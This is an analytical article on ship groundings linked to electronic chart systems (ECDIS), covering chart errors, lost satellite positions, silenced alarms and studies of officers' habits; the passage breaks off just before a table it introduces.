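The headline of The Maritime Executive's news report *ATSB* (2026) described the chief mate as "distracted by ECDIS". That phrase fairly describes the missed turn at 0512, but it is a poor explanation of the grounding 13 minutes later. According to ATSB's timeline, the chief mate was steering by hand within half a minute of approaching the end of the first route, and had the ship back on its track about seven minutes before it hit the reef.

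The extra speed probably mattered more by then. The new leg between the two halves of the turn was only 0.18 nautical miles long, which would have taken nearly two minutes at 5.6 knots but took about 80 seconds at 8.1 knots. It was also dark, with no lights visible ashore, and the chief mate couldn't match the islands to the chart. The ECDIS delay still matters because the chief mate increased power during the hard turn that followed it. AMSA detained the ship on 29 December because it suspected hull damage and failures in how the crew and company ran the ship's safety-management system.

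The three makers' systems handled an unchecked route differently. The Furuno on CFL Performer let the officers use it and showed its name in red. The Maris on Muros ran the check immediately but let the officer dismiss the results. The Transas on Coral Adventurer would not load the route until the officer had dealt with the listed dangers. The Transas gives the best protection against a route across a sandbank, but here the officer had to deal with the list just as the ship had to turn. The chief mate had had 65 minutes to run the check after changing the route. A mandatory check at 0407, when the ship was still in open water, would have combined the Maris's immediate check with the Transas's requirement to deal with the dangers.

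Two months earlier, the Australian icebreaker Nuyina had also grounded while its crew were working out a new route. According to gCaptain's *ATSB Preliminary Report Sheds Light on Research Icebreaker's Grounding Off Heard Island* (2026), the master planned a short move along the coast on the ECDIS at the back of the bridge, but the route didn't appear on the front one. While he tried to fix this, the second officer kept the ship moving along a bearing line left on the screen from an earlier drone survey. The line led through a narrow gap between a charted bank and an unsurveyed area, and the ship touched the bottom.

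## Nova Cura and Royal Majesty: when the chart or the position is wrong

An ECDIS depth alarm depends on an accurate position and an accurate chart. In most cases so far, both were good enough for a well-configured system to give a useful warning, although an old survey made Commodore Clipper's grounding off Guernsey worse. If the chart shows a reef in the wrong place, or the ECDIS has the wrong position for the ship, the alarm can fail to sound even when every setting is correct.

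The Dutch freighter Nova Cura hit a reef in April 2016 where its ECDIS showed 112 m of water. The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran onto a shoal in June 1995, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought they were. Royal Majesty had no ECDIS, but a ferry with one had a similar accident in 2023.

### A reef 400 m from its charted position

Nova Cura, a 107 m ship with a crew of seven, was carrying 4,400 tonnes of steel products from Eregli, on Turkey's Black Sea coast, to Izmir. The second mate had planned a route west of the Greek island of Lesbos. During the voyage the destination changed to Aliaga, where the ship could load a container on 20 April if it arrived before 1600. The captain switched to a route north of Lesbos, through the Mytilini Strait, because it would save two hours. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Digital navigation* (2017), he didn't redo the voyage planning.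 The ECDIS already held a chart of the strait, so he didn't need to order one.

Shortly before 0800 the first mate noticed that a waypoint on the new route was 415 m from some charted shallows called Lamnas Reef, which he thought was too close. He told the captain, and together they moved the waypoint to between 500 and 600 m away, which would have been enough if the chart had been accurate. On CFL Performer and Muros, no second person had found the danger in the changed route and moved the line away from it.

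At 0955 the ship shuddered and stopped. From the bridge wing, the captain could see rocks through the clear water. The ECDIS still showed a depth of 112 m, with the reef about 400 m to the north. Cross bearings confirmed the satellite position, so the chart was wrong.

The reef tore open all the double-bottom tanks and flooded the engine room. About a week later a storm shifted the ship on the rock and breached the hold. The ship was a total loss and eventually went to Aliaga to be scrapped.

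Better ECDIS settings would hardly have helped. The ship drew 5.8 m, and no sensible safety contour setting would have marked 112 m as shallow. A wide look-ahead zone might have touched the charted reef to port, but the captain already knew about that reef and thought he had left enough room.

### How a 1967 survey got onto the screen

The Greek navy's hydrographic service surveyed the Mytilini Strait in 1967 with analogue equipment. When ships began to need electronic charts, the service had only four vessels and gave priority to the major ports. It produced the strait's ENC in 2004 by digitising its paper chart. As a result, Nova Cura's satellite receiver was giving a very accurate position on a chart that showed the reef about 400 m out of place.

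The United Kingdom Hydrographic Office had a better paper chart of the strait, which included information from satellite images and showed shallow water where Nova Cura struck. A country can publish a paper chart of another country's waters, but it needs permission to publish an ENC of them. In 2013 the Office produced an ECDIS overlay showing the differences between its paper chart and the Greek ENC. Whether a ship could get the overlay depended on its chart supplier, and Nova Cura didn't have it.

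The screen did show one clue. The reef lies across the border between Greece and Turkey, where the two countries' ENCs meet, and the blue shallow area in the Turkish ENC ended abruptly at the border. Reefs don't end at borders, but the crew saw nothing unusual. The regional centres that check ENCs before distribution look for such mismatches and report them to the country that made the chart. They don't check whether the depths are right, and the country can still publish a chart that doesn't match its neighbour's.

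### The grade that the crew didn't see

An ENC does contain a warning about poor surveys, in its CATZOC grades. The channel where Commodore Clipper grounded had grade B on this scale:

| Grade | Possible error in position | Possible error in a depth of 10 m | Unknown dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5 m | 0.6 m | Survey found all significant features |
| A2 | 20 m | 1.2 m | Survey found all significant features |
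| B | 50 m | 1.2 m | Not expected, but possible |
| C | 500 m | 2.5 m | Depth anomalies may be expected |
| D | Worse than C | Worse than C | Large depth anomalies may be expected |
| U | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |

The Greek ENC had grade U, which gives the officer no number to add to the safety margin. A cautious officer would have to assume that the survey was no better than grade C and keep well over 500 m from the reef. According to the Dutch Safety Board, Nova Cura's crew allowed about 400 m. That distance would have been generous on a chart graded A or B.

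The captain and the second mate didn't know the chart's grade and weren't familiar with CATZOC, although the officers had taken a general ECDIS course. A paper chart always includes a small diagram of its sources, but an ECDIS hides the CATZOC layer until an officer turns it on from a menu. The layer's symbols clutter the chart, so the investigators recommended turning it on briefly during planning. An officer can also call up the year and type of survey for any point on the chart, but on some models this takes several menus.

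An officer thus has to suspect the data before seeing the warning about them. The rest of the display gives little reason to suspect them, because an ECDIS draws a 1967 survey with the same colours and sharp lines as a new one. A scanned paper chart breaks up into pixels when an officer zooms in too far, but an ENC stores each object separately, so the ECDIS can redraw it cleanly. This makes old data look more precise than they are.

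Officers who know about the survey grades can still make mistakes with them. Pipchenko and colleagues gave 875 deck officers a short route-planning exercise and found that mistakes in calculating the safety depth often came from applying the survey grade incorrectly.

### The lights on Lesbos

Nova Cura's crew had another source of information that didn't depend on the reef's charted position. Two lighthouses on Lesbos show different colours in different directions. A ship near Lamnas Reef is in the green sector of one and the red sector of the other, and Nova Cura grounded where these sectors overlap. The captain had seen the lights but assumed that one marked a different shoal.

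The standard ECDIS display leaves out the lines that separate the coloured sectors. If an officer turns them on, the ECDIS draws them for every light on the chart, and they stop short of the danger, whereas on a paper chart they reach it. The sailing directions, a book describing the coast and its hazards, explained the reef and the lights, but nobody consulted them for the new route.

The Dutch investigators concluded that the ship would not have gone there if the captain had prepared properly for the change of route. They were probably right, mainly because the lights would have shown him that the ship was heading into danger. The sailing directions might only have mentioned a reef he already knew about, and grade U might only have worried him.

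The investigators also criticised hydrographic services for putting old data into a new system, and asked the International Hydrographic Organization to set conditions for the age and reliability of the data in ENCs. In this strait, having no ENC might have been safer than having one based on an old survey. Dutch ships without paper charts could use a scanned chart only where no suitable ENC was available, and a scan of the British chart would have shown the shallow water. Elsewhere, the scanned chart may well come from the same old survey as the ENC.

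### How Royal Majesty lost its position

Royal Majesty's equipment predates IMO's 2002 approval of ECDIS as a replacement for paper charts. Its officers plotted positions on paper. An autopilot steered the ship along a programmed route, and a radar screen showed a simple map of the route and nearby buoys. The accident shows in unusual detail how a ship can lose its satellite position without anyone noticing, but it can't show how officers use electronic charts.

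The ship left St George's, Bermuda, for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the United States' transport accident investigators, reconstructs what happened next:

1. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the satellite antenna came loose at its connector. The cable ran across the roof of the bridge, where crew members could trip over it.
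2. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's position from its last known position, course and speed. It chirped for one second and showed "SOL" and "DR" on a screen less than 9 cm wide. It also had a switch for an external alarm, but there was no alarm connected to it.
3. The receiver kept sending positions to the autopilot, still labelled as coming from GPS. It marked them as invalid, but the autopilot's software didn't read that mark. The autopilot's maker had expected a receiver without satellite data to send blank fields or stop sending.
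4. The autopilot steered by these estimates and no longer corrected for the wind and current, which pushed the ship to the west.

The autopilot did have a check on its position. It calculated its own dead-reckoning position and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the receiver's by more than 200 m. But both devices now used the same method, with data from the same compass and speed log:

*receiver's position = last good position + movement from compass and speed log*

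*autopilot's position = last good position + movement from compass and speed log*

*true position = last good position + movement from compass and speed log + drift*

The first two always agreed, however far the ship drifted. The ship drifted 17 nautical miles in about 33 hours, an average of half a knot. At that rate, a comparison with a real satellite position would have set off the alarm in about 13 minutes.

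The NTSB states that the crew failed to notice the error for more than 34 hours. It seems to count from the departure, because the logged receiver data show that the satellite position finally disappeared at about 1311 on 9 June, about 33 hours before the ship grounded at 2225 the next day.

### What the officers could have noticed

The officers knew what "SOL" and "DR" meant, but all of them testified they hadn't seen the letters. They had relied on the alarm instead. When the satellite signal had failed for a few minutes in the past, the radar map had jumped about and the autopilot's alarm had usually sounded. This time the map moved smoothly and the alarm stayed silent, so they had no reason to think anything was wrong. The investigators borrowed the aviation term "primary/backup inversion" for this habit of using a backup warning in place of the main display.

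The officers also plotted a position on the paper chart every hour, as the master required, but they copied it from the satellite receiver. When the master came to the bridge, he compared the paper chart with the radar map and found that they agreed, but they would have agreed even if the position was wrong, because both used the same receiver.

A second receiver, using the land-based radio system Loran-C, showed the correct position when the ship grounded. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 1700 and 1800 and found them about a mile apart. At the average rate of drift, they should have been about 14 miles apart by then. The investigators concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking them.

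The evidence outside the ship became stronger during the last evening:

| Time on 10 June | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1845 to 1920 | A radar target appears where the chief officer expects the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes | He assumes it is that buoy but can't see it in the sun's glare. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the right one |
| About 2030 | Lookouts report a yellow light, then high red lights to port | The second officer acknowledges the reports but does nothing. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket |
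| 2042 | A fishing vessel calls a cruise ship by radio and gives its position, far to the west of the lanes | Nobody on Royal Majesty replies |
| About 2145 | The master asks whether the second officer has seen the next buoy | The second officer says yes, although he hasn't |
| Shortly after 2210 | A lookout reports blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledges the report but does nothing |
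| 2220 | The ship swerves unexpectedly | The second officer starts steering by hand. The master runs to the bridge and finds Nantucket on radar less than 10 miles away |

The chief officer's mistake is understandable, since the wrong buoy appeared at about the right time, bearing and distance. The second officer's false report is much harder to excuse. He explained that the satellite receiver showed the ship on its track and that perhaps the radar hadn't picked up the buoy. This is a particularly clear case of automation bias, because he used the display to dismiss evidence that could have shown the display was wrong.

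The radio call was a weaker clue. It wasn't urgent, it came in the middle of a conversation in Portuguese, and the position was about 17 miles from where the second officer believed he was. The investigators thought it reasonable that he didn't respond.

The echo sounder's alarm was also set to 0 m, which the crew used in port to keep it quiet. At its usual setting of 3 m, it might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. The only radar in use was on its 6-mile range, which was too short to show Nantucket.

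Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million. The NTSB attributed the accident to the officers' overreliance on automation, the company's poor training, faults in the design and use of the bridge system, and the second officer's failure to act. The design faults explain why the ship drifted without an alarm, but not the last two hours, when an officer could have found out where the red lights were just by looking at a chart.

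### The same failure with an ECDIS

The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MARCO POLO* (2025) describes a similar accident on a modern ferry. On 22 October 2023, Marco Polo was sailing from Trelleborg to Karlshamn, in southern Sweden, with 46 passengers. A date fault stopped the satellite receiver at 0200, just as the third officer was relieving the second officer. The ECDIS then switched to dead reckoning.

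This time alarms sounded on several devices for about ten minutes, and the crew acknowledged them all. The second officer knew that the receiver had lost its signal. He saw that the ship's other receiver was working, assumed that his colleague knew what to do, and left. Nobody used the switch at the chart table to change to the working one.

The ECDIS calculated that the ship was drifting 2 degrees to starboard of its heading, when it was drifting 2 to 3 degrees to port. An error of 4 to 5 degrees over two hours at 17 knots moves a ship 2.4 to 3 nautical miles sideways. Marco Polo should have passed 0.8 nautical miles east of the island of Hanö but passed west of it, while the ECDIS still showed it on the planned route.

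At 0513 the ship struck a shoal, shook for about 20 seconds and slowed from 17 knots to 9. It slid into deeper water and sped up again. The master came to the bridge, checked the ECDIS and saw that the ship was on its track. Eleven minutes later it ran hard aground. The ECDIS showed 30 m of water, so the master concluded that the ship had lost propulsion and was drifting.

At 0624 he called the Swedish rescue centre. The operator looked at the position broadcast by the ship's identification transmitter (AIS) and told him that he seemed to be on a shoal. He replied that his ECDIS showed deep water. He realised that the ECDIS was wrong only after the centre called back at 0649 and asked him to check a paper chart. By then heavy fuel oil was leaking into the sea.

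The ECDIS had continued to indicate that it was using dead reckoning, but only in a small field at the side of the screen. The radar beside it showed the position in red, with the words "Dead Reckoned". These labels were easy to miss next to a ship symbol moving smoothly along its route.

The radar picture was unaffected and showed land on both sides of the ship. Infomarine's *Lessons learned*, which reposts The Nautical Institute's advice on evidently the same accident, points out that two distances measured by radar would have shown the ship's true position. The crew hadn't plotted any positions on the paper charts, which were the required backup, and the echo sounder was off until after the second grounding.

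The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority blamed Marco Polo's grounding on inadequate procedures for navigating after losing the satellite signal, and on the crew's reliance on a single navigation method. A better alarm would have fixed part of the problem on Royal Majesty, but Marco Polo's crew had such an alarm and treated it as a nuisance.

### Officers in a simulator

The experiment by Pipchenko and colleagues suggests that these crews weren't unusually careless. Its 105 deck officers averaged almost 22 years at sea. They took a simulated 236 m car carrier east through the Singapore Strait in daylight and good visibility, with five other ships under way nearby and a 1-knot current. Within a few minutes, the instructors switched off both position sensors without warning, leaving the officers with radar and dead reckoning.

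Officers who failed repeated the exercise, up to a total of three attempts:

| Result | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Grounding | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Near miss | 89 | 10 | 2 |
| Safe passage | 12 | 81 | 10 |
| Officers taking part | 105 | 93 | 12 |

Only 11% of the officers passed safely on the first attempt. Most of the others didn't notice until the last moment that the satellite position had been lost, even though the simulated failure was in one way easier to spot than the real ones. The data disappeared from the screen, and some officers saw that the ship symbol had stopped moving, whereas on Royal Majesty and Marco Polo the symbol kept moving and looked plausible.

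Most officers succeeded on the second attempt, which suggests that they could navigate without satellites once they knew they had to. But by then they also knew what was going to fail, an advantage officers at sea don't have.

The published results don't support the claim in the study's abstract that grounding becomes much more likely at every rank. Three groundings among 105 officers is a rate of just under 3%. The study gives no grounding rates by rank, and its comparisons between ranks come from the separate route-planning exercise. It also had no control group navigating the same strait with working sensors. There were more near misses, but they are harder to interpret because they include any approach to a ship or hazard closer than a limit the researchers had calculated. The experiment is good evidence that experienced officers can fail to notice a lost position, but it doesn't show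 how often they would run aground.

### Jamming, spoofing and MSC Antonia

A satellite position can also fail because somebody interferes with the signal. Jamming drowns out the satellites' signals with radio noise, so the receiver usually loses its position. Spoofing replaces them with false signals, so the receiver may calculate a wrong position and present it as valid. News reports often use "jamming" for both.

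On 10 May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea. Several companies that analyse ship-tracking data quickly blamed interference:

- Schuler (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port*, reported that the data firm Windward considered spoofing the likely cause.
- Two days later, Schuler's *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (2025) reported the conclusion of another tracking firm, Pole Star Global. Its analyst called the interference jamming but described false signals, which would make it spoofing.
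- Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) cited a casualty report by Lloyd's List Intelligence. The ship's broadcast position had made large jumps before the grounding, and one put it about 80 km inland.

These attributions come from analysts, even where a headline says "confirms", and no accident investigator appears to have published a conclusion about the cause. According to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*, the ship's operator, MSC, had not publicly confirmed spoofing either. Early accounts also disagreed about where the ship grounded. Schuler put the grounding close to the port of Jeddah, while Riviera's *MSC box ship grounds in apparent GPS jamming incident* put it about 100 nautical miles away.

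The tracking data are good evidence of interference. The Maritime Executive's *MSC Containership Aground in Red Sea is a Possible Victim* also quoted a warning that interference between Jeddah and Port Sudan was forcing ships to use backup methods. But the data don't show what the officers saw. On Marco Polo the AIS broadcast the right position while the ECDIS displayed the wrong one, and the opposite could happen. The officers would probably have noticed if their ship had appeared 80 km inland on their display. To show that spoofing caused the grounding, an investigator would need the ship's own recordings and the officers' account of how they were navigating.

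The Swedish investigators did this kind of work for Marco Polo and found that a national monitoring network had recorded no satellite disruption in the area. A Danish correction signal had been unreliable that night, but experts advised that it couldn't have caused the loss of position. An outsider with only the tracking data and the date might easily have blamed interference for that grounding too.

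Interference is a real problem, whether or not it caused MSC Antonia's grounding. In October 2025, five months after the grounding, MSCIO's *Weekly Report* (2025), from the European Union's naval operation in the region, still mapped incidents of it. The Swedish investigators recommended that their government look for ways to reduce the risk of shipping accidents caused by satellite disruption.

Windward's figures are less useful for measuring the danger to navigation. The firm reported that the average jump in an affected ship's position grew from 600 km in late 2024 to 6,300 km in early 2025. That average measures how far the false positions were from the true ones, not how many ships received them or ran aground. A 6,300 km jump is also much easier to notice than a 400 m error, which was enough to wreck Nova Cura when it occurred in the chart.

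## How common these habits are, and whether electronic charts prevent groundings

The crews of these seven ships all navigated by ECDIS, and investigators have published a full report on each grounding.

| Ship | Who drew the route | Safety contour | Alarms | On the bridge | Evidence outside the ECDIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFL Performer, 2008 | Chief officer, with the master's help, during the voyage | 30 m, five times the draught | Sound worked, but no look-ahead zone, so no depth alarm | Second officer | A buoy on the wrong side of the ship |
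| CSL Thames, 2011 | Safe route, which the third officer left to avoid a yacht | 10 m; the ship touched bottom at 10.13 m | Depth alarm on screen, sound disconnected | Third officer and helmsman, with the master at the back | Rocky coast ahead |
| Ovit, 2013 | Third officer; nobody checked it | 30 m; the company's formula gave 13.35 m | No sound, and no contour alarm on screen | Chief officer and cadet | Flashing buoys on the bank |
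| Commodore Clipper, 2014 | Approved company route, from which the ship strayed | 5 m; the ship needed 6.3 m | Off-track alarm on screen, sound off, look-ahead zone off | Master, two officers and helmsman | Leading marks, which the officers saw but thought left them room |
| Nova Cura, 2016 | Captain switched routes during the voyage | No sensible setting would have helped | None possible, because the chart showed 112 m | Captain | Coloured lights on Lesbos |
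| Muros, 2016 | Second officer, while on watch | 8.5 m, shown as 10 m | Sound disabled, look-ahead zone off | Second officer and lookout | Unexplained loss of speed |
| Marco Polo, 2023 | Safe route, but the ECDIS had the wrong position | Irrelevant with the wrong position | Sounded for ten minutes; the crew acknowledged them | Third officer | Land on both sides on radar |

On the five ships with an adequate chart and a correct position, nobody heard an alarm for shallow water. The look-ahead zone was unset, switched off or very narrow on four of them, and on Ovit another setting had probably stopped the contour alarm. Four of the five had no alarm sound, each for a different reason, so no single repair or rule would have restored the sound on all four.

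The groundings have less in common in the other columns. Two safety contours were much too deep, two were too shallow, and the one on Muros was reasonable. The officers in charge ranged from a third officer to a master with long experience, and Commodore Clipper grounded with four people on the bridge. Some crews had plotted a route across a sandbank, while others had a good route.

Every row has an entry in the last column partly because of hindsight. An investigator who knows where the ship ran aground can nearly always find a buoy, a light or a change in speed that should have worried someone. Other crews presumably overlook similar clues and arrive safely.

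DMAIB found a similar pattern in a longer list of 15 groundings between 2008 and 2017 in which the setup or use of an ECDIS played a part. The list includes all the groundings above except Marco Polo. In seven of the 15, the alarm sound was off or broken. In an eighth, either nobody had set the alarm or it had failed to go off.

In one of the additional cases, the Australian border-patrol cutter ABFC Roebuck Bay hit Henry Reef, off Queensland, in September 2017 after its crew changed the route. The navigator believed that the ECDIS would not save a route across a charted danger, but it did. The chart marked the reef with a single point, which the look-ahead zone probably missed. Somebody had also permanently muted the buzzer.

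A list of groundings can't show how common these habits are, because it leaves out every ship that avoided running aground even though its crew had silenced the alarms. Finding out how common they are requires observing ordinary voyages.

### What investigators saw on 31 ships

Between February and July 2018, British and Danish investigators interviewed 155 ECDIS users and observed voyages in European waters on 31 ships of various types (MAIB, *Application and usability of ECDIS safety study*, 2021). They wanted to know whether the findings of accident investigations applied to the wider industry, according to the heads of the two agencies (Hilduberg and Moll, *Application and usability of ECDIS*, 2021).

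Hilduberg and Moll wrote that "most operators disabled the alarms or ignored alerts". Some crews left the safety depth or look-ahead zone unset, so there was nothing to trigger an alarm. Others muted the sound, or physically disabled the sounder if the software didn't allow muting. On other ships the alarms stayed on, but officers routinely acknowledged them without finding out what had caused them.

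The investigators had some sympathy for this in pilotage waters, where alarms are most frequent and several people are already looking out of the window. They found it harder to understand in coastal and open waters, where alarms are rarer, an officer may be alone, and many of the groundings happened.

A possible explanation is their finding that many users were reluctant to change settings under way because they weren't sure what would happen or how to restore the old ones. An officer who silences the alarms for a harbour may therefore leave them silent for the sea passage. Condor gave a similar reason for keeping Commodore Clipper's alarms silent for the whole passage.

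The habit continued after the fieldwork ended. When the ship Kaami ran aground in the Minches, off western Scotland, in 2020, MAIB (2021) recorded that the buzzer settings on its ECDIS were all at zero.

**Contours that can't mark safe water.** Voyage planners' most common complaint was that they couldn't use the safety contour to separate safe water from unsafe. Admiralty (2026), the British chart publisher's guidance, explains that electronic charts typically have contours at 2, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50 m, often inherited from paper charts. The cost of rounding up to the next one depends on where the ship's figure happens to fall:

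| Depth the ship needs | Contour the ECDIS uses | Usable water marked as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7 m | 5 m | 0.3 m band |
| 9.5 m | 10 m | 0.5 m band |
| 10.5 m | 20 m | 9.5 m band |

The first row is Admiralty's example, and the other two are simple arithmetic. A ship that needs 10.5 m of water instead of 9.5 m can lose the use of its safety contour in an ordinary port approach.

That step is a problem for many ships. Ships drawing more than 10 m made 31% of departures from United States ports in 2020, according to official data cited in a presentation published by NOAA, the agency that charts US coasts.

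Some companies approved workarounds, some officers invented their own, and others ignored the contour. Users asked for more closely spaced contours and live tidal data, which would have helped with the cause of many alarms as well as the noise.

Most users could easily load a route, move a waypoint and zoom, but most found it hard to explain the safety settings or alerts. Some planners didn't know the difference between the safety contour and the safety depth. Officers with a problem usually asked the colleague who planned the voyages and opened the manual only as a last resort. One ferry's third officer looked up "guard zone" in the manual and found nothing because the maker called it "lookahead".

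The route check was unpopular. Planners who used it could easily miss a serious warning among the trivial ones, and some skipped it and checked the route only by eye. The second officer of Muros seems to have been fairly typical in this respect.

Many companies responded to the complexity by specifying fixed settings in their manuals. This helped officers who didn't know what to enter and made practice more consistent within a fleet. But fixed settings can't suit every stretch of water, and an officer who follows the manual has little reason to learn how to adjust them. The few users with expert knowledge mostly worked for cruise or tanker companies that had invested in their own training or procedures.

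The investigators also found that officers everywhere used AIS broadcasts of other ships' positions as part of their lookout. An ECDIS can use these broadcasts to calculate the closest point of approach (CPA) and the time to it (TCPA). Some officers judged collision risk by accepting these results at face value. A cruise ship officer told the investigators, "Probably everyone uses AIS more than they should."

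Radar measures the distance and direction of the other ship directly. AIS compares two reported positions, so an error in either ship's satellite receiver affects the result. If the other ship's reported position is off by 0.3 nautical miles, a CPA displayed as 0.5 miles could really be 0.2. The displayed figure looks equally precise whether or not it is accurate. DMAIB thought the data's general accuracy encouraged officers to forget where the data came from.

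### Why reliance grows

The investigators made a similar argument about the ship's own position. Users rely on an ECDIS because it is generally reliable and normally warns them when the satellite position is lost or becomes less accurate. Checking it with bearings or radar ranges seldom reveals a discrepancy, so some officers came to see the checks as a distraction. Only those who had experienced a bad chart or an unannounced satellite fault fully understood why they were making them.

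An officer who checks the position once an hour, eight hours a day, makes 720 checks in 90 days at sea. If all of them agree with the screen, it takes some discipline to do the next one properly. The officer's trust is reasonable, since it comes from long experience of the equipment. But almost all of that experience is from days when the position was right, so the officer has learned little from it about what to do when the position is wrong.

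Officers' distrust of the alarms also comes from experience. The investigators therefore doubted that scolding officers for overreliance would work if the system's design caused the behaviour.

They also found that officers stared at the screen less than some masters and pilots had complained. In open water, such as the Bay of Biscay, officers rarely looked at the ECDIS because there was almost nothing on it. They became absorbed in it when the situation got busier, which is also when a good lookout matters more. Some felt they looked out of the window more than before, because they no longer had to walk to the chart table to plot a position.

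All the users agreed that the live position made navigation safer. It also saves time, although the investigators didn't measure how officers used that time. In a passage quoted by Seatrade Maritime, they wrote that officers "presumably" spent it on tasks such as keeping a lookout and checking the position by other means. The assumption about checking fits poorly with their finding that some officers thought such checks were counterproductive.

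### How far the study can be generalised

A study of 31 ships in European waters can show that these habits exist on ordinary voyages and help explain them, but it can't establish what percentage of the world's officers have them. The investigators chose interviews and observation for this reason, and their use of "most" and "some" reflects their judgement rather than survey results.

The 155 users also provide less evidence than users from 155 separate ships would. The study had five users for every ship, and officers on the same ship share an ECDIS, a company manual and often a master's preferences about alarms. If one crew has disconnected the alarm sounder, all its officers will report that it is disconnected.

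The interviewers were accident investigators, which could have biased the results either way. They knew which faults to look for, but officers had good reason to hide those faults from them. Even so, many officers admitted to ignoring or disabling alarms, which makes the central finding fairly convincing. The habit is unlikely to be common on these ships but rare everywhere else.

### Surveys and error counts

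In a survey on bridge alarms published in 2019 by the Shipowners' Club, a marine insurer, 45% of respondents agreed that crews silenced alarms without investigating them because of alarm fatigue. The figure was 44% among masters, 41% among chief officers, 48% among second officers and 60% among third officers.

Respondents agreed that the practice happened, not that they did it themselves, and they may have been thinking of the many bridge alarms other than those of the ECDIS. DMAIB, which quotes the results, doesn't give the number of respondents, so the higher figure for third officers may be partly chance. Still, the survey suggests that the practice is familiar at every rank, including to masters, who are in a position to stop it.

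For *De vanligaste handhavandefel av ECDIS* (The most common operating errors of ECDIS), Frisk and Friberg (2024), two students at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, selected 12 reports from a European database on groundings between 2011 and 2021. They found 39 errors of 14 types, an average of just over three errors per grounding. The most common error involved an alarm sound that someone had deliberately turned off or that the operator knew was broken.

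The average suggests that correcting one mistake would often have left two others. But the students only included groundings in which misuse of the ECDIS had contributed, so their count can't show how often officers make these errors on voyages that end safely. Several of the ships are probably also on DMAIB's list, so the two sets of cases shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

*From Paper to Digital*, by Hasanspahić, Brčić and colleagues, cites a wider review in which Turna and Öztürk examined 80 accident reports from 2008 to 2018. They judged that the ECDIS or its charts had contributed significantly to 22 of the accidents, or 28%. This is a share of investigated accidents, not the chance that an ECDIS will cause one, and many ships in those years still used paper charts.

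The largest set of figures comes from NorthStandard, another marine insurer. Infomarine's *ECDIS knowledge gaps exposed*, reposted from the shipping news site Safety4Sea, summarises the insurer's 2026 report on more than 5,000 assessments of officers' knowledge since February 2024. Half of those assessed struggled to distinguish alarms from other alerts and highlights. Nearly half of the bridge teams failed to prioritise the correct chart scale when planning a passage, and nearly two-thirds of crews had trouble recognising chart updates and understanding their contents. Some respondents reportedly believed that GPS was 100% accurate.

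NorthStandard ran the assessments on its own platform, so it has an interest in results that make such testing look necessary. As an insurer that pays for groundings, it also has an interest in finding real weaknesses. A more basic problem is that the crews were presumably those whose managers chose to use the platform, and they may be better or worse than average. The assessments also measure only what officers know, which may differ from how they act. An officer could confuse the official terms for two kinds of alert and still respond sensibly to both, or know the terms perfectly and still mute the buzzer.

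NorthStandard also found that many teams relied too much on the automatic route check and didn't inspect the route by eye. The British and Danish investigators found planners who did the opposite. Both findings could easily be true, since the same planner may well trust a short list of warnings and ignore a long one.

Officers rate their own ECDIS knowledge more highly than NorthStandard's test results would suggest. Hasanspahić and colleagues analysed answers collected from 154 working seafarers in 2021 and 2022. Asked whether they knew enough to use an ECDIS "proficiently and flawlessly", the seafarers gave a median answer of 5 out of 5. NorthStandard tested different people, so the comparison is loose, but asking officers to explain a safety contour is clearly a better check of their knowledge than asking them to rate themselves.

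In the same survey, 84% agreed that ECDIS had contributed to safe navigation and only 3% disagreed. Respondents were more divided on whether modern navigation had reduced awareness and led to overreliance on electronic aids, with 38% agreeing, 31% disagreeing and 31% neutral. These figures don't support the paper's later claim that "most respondents" believed these systems reduce awareness. Respondents were mostly senior officers, and the sample came largely through personal contacts, so it may not represent seafarers in general.

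### The forecast of fewer groundings

Before ECDIS became compulsory, several governments asked whether it would prevent enough accidents to justify its cost. They used a formal safety assessment, IMO's method for comparing the expected benefit of a safety measure with its cost.

Fjæreide, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2005), in *Formal Safety Assessment of Electronic Chart Display and Information System (ECDIS)*, carried out one such assessment at the classification society DNV for authorities in Norway, Sweden, Denmark and the United Kingdom. They modelled a large tanker, a small tanker and a bulk carrier, each on one typical route. The calculation had two parts:

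*groundings per ship-year = dangerous courses per ship-year × chance that the crew fails to avoid grounding*

A ship-year is one ship operating for one year. The researchers estimated the first part from the route. For the second, they built a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked causes in which the probabilities for each cause depend on the causes before it. For example, a link might run from the officer's workload to the chance of noticing a danger. They took the probabilities from statistics where possible and from experts' judgement otherwise, then compared a ship with an ECDIS to one without.

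ECDIS reduced the modelled risk of grounding by about 36% on all three ships. The main benefits listed were more time for navigation, a clearer view of the waterway and easier chart updating. Alarms were not among them, so the widespread silencing of alarms weakens the forecast less than one might expect. But the forecast also assumed that qualified, trained people would use the equipment and that electronic charts would cover the whole route. Later evidence about officers' knowledge makes the first assumption look optimistic.

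The figure also applies only once a ship is on a dangerous course. It doesn't include any effect of ECDIS on how often ships get onto one, and ECDIS could make that more or less common. A live position can stop a ship from drifting towards a shoal, but CFL Performer and Muros were on dangerous courses because somebody had redrawn a route on a screen in a few minutes. A 56% increase in dangerous courses would cancel the whole benefit, since 0.64 × 1.56 is about 1. There is no particular reason to think ECDIS causes an increase that large, but the model doesn't rule it out.

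PortNews' *Push for mandatory electronic charts continues* (2007) left out these qualifications when it reported DNV's claim that mandatory ECDIS would probably reduce the number of groundings by a third.

**How many groundings is that?** The model predicted far more groundings than the casualty database contained, which matters for the cost-benefit result. DNV put the cost of an ECDIS at $75,000 per ship over its life. The last column below is a rough check that reduces the benefit in proportion to the recorded grounding rate:

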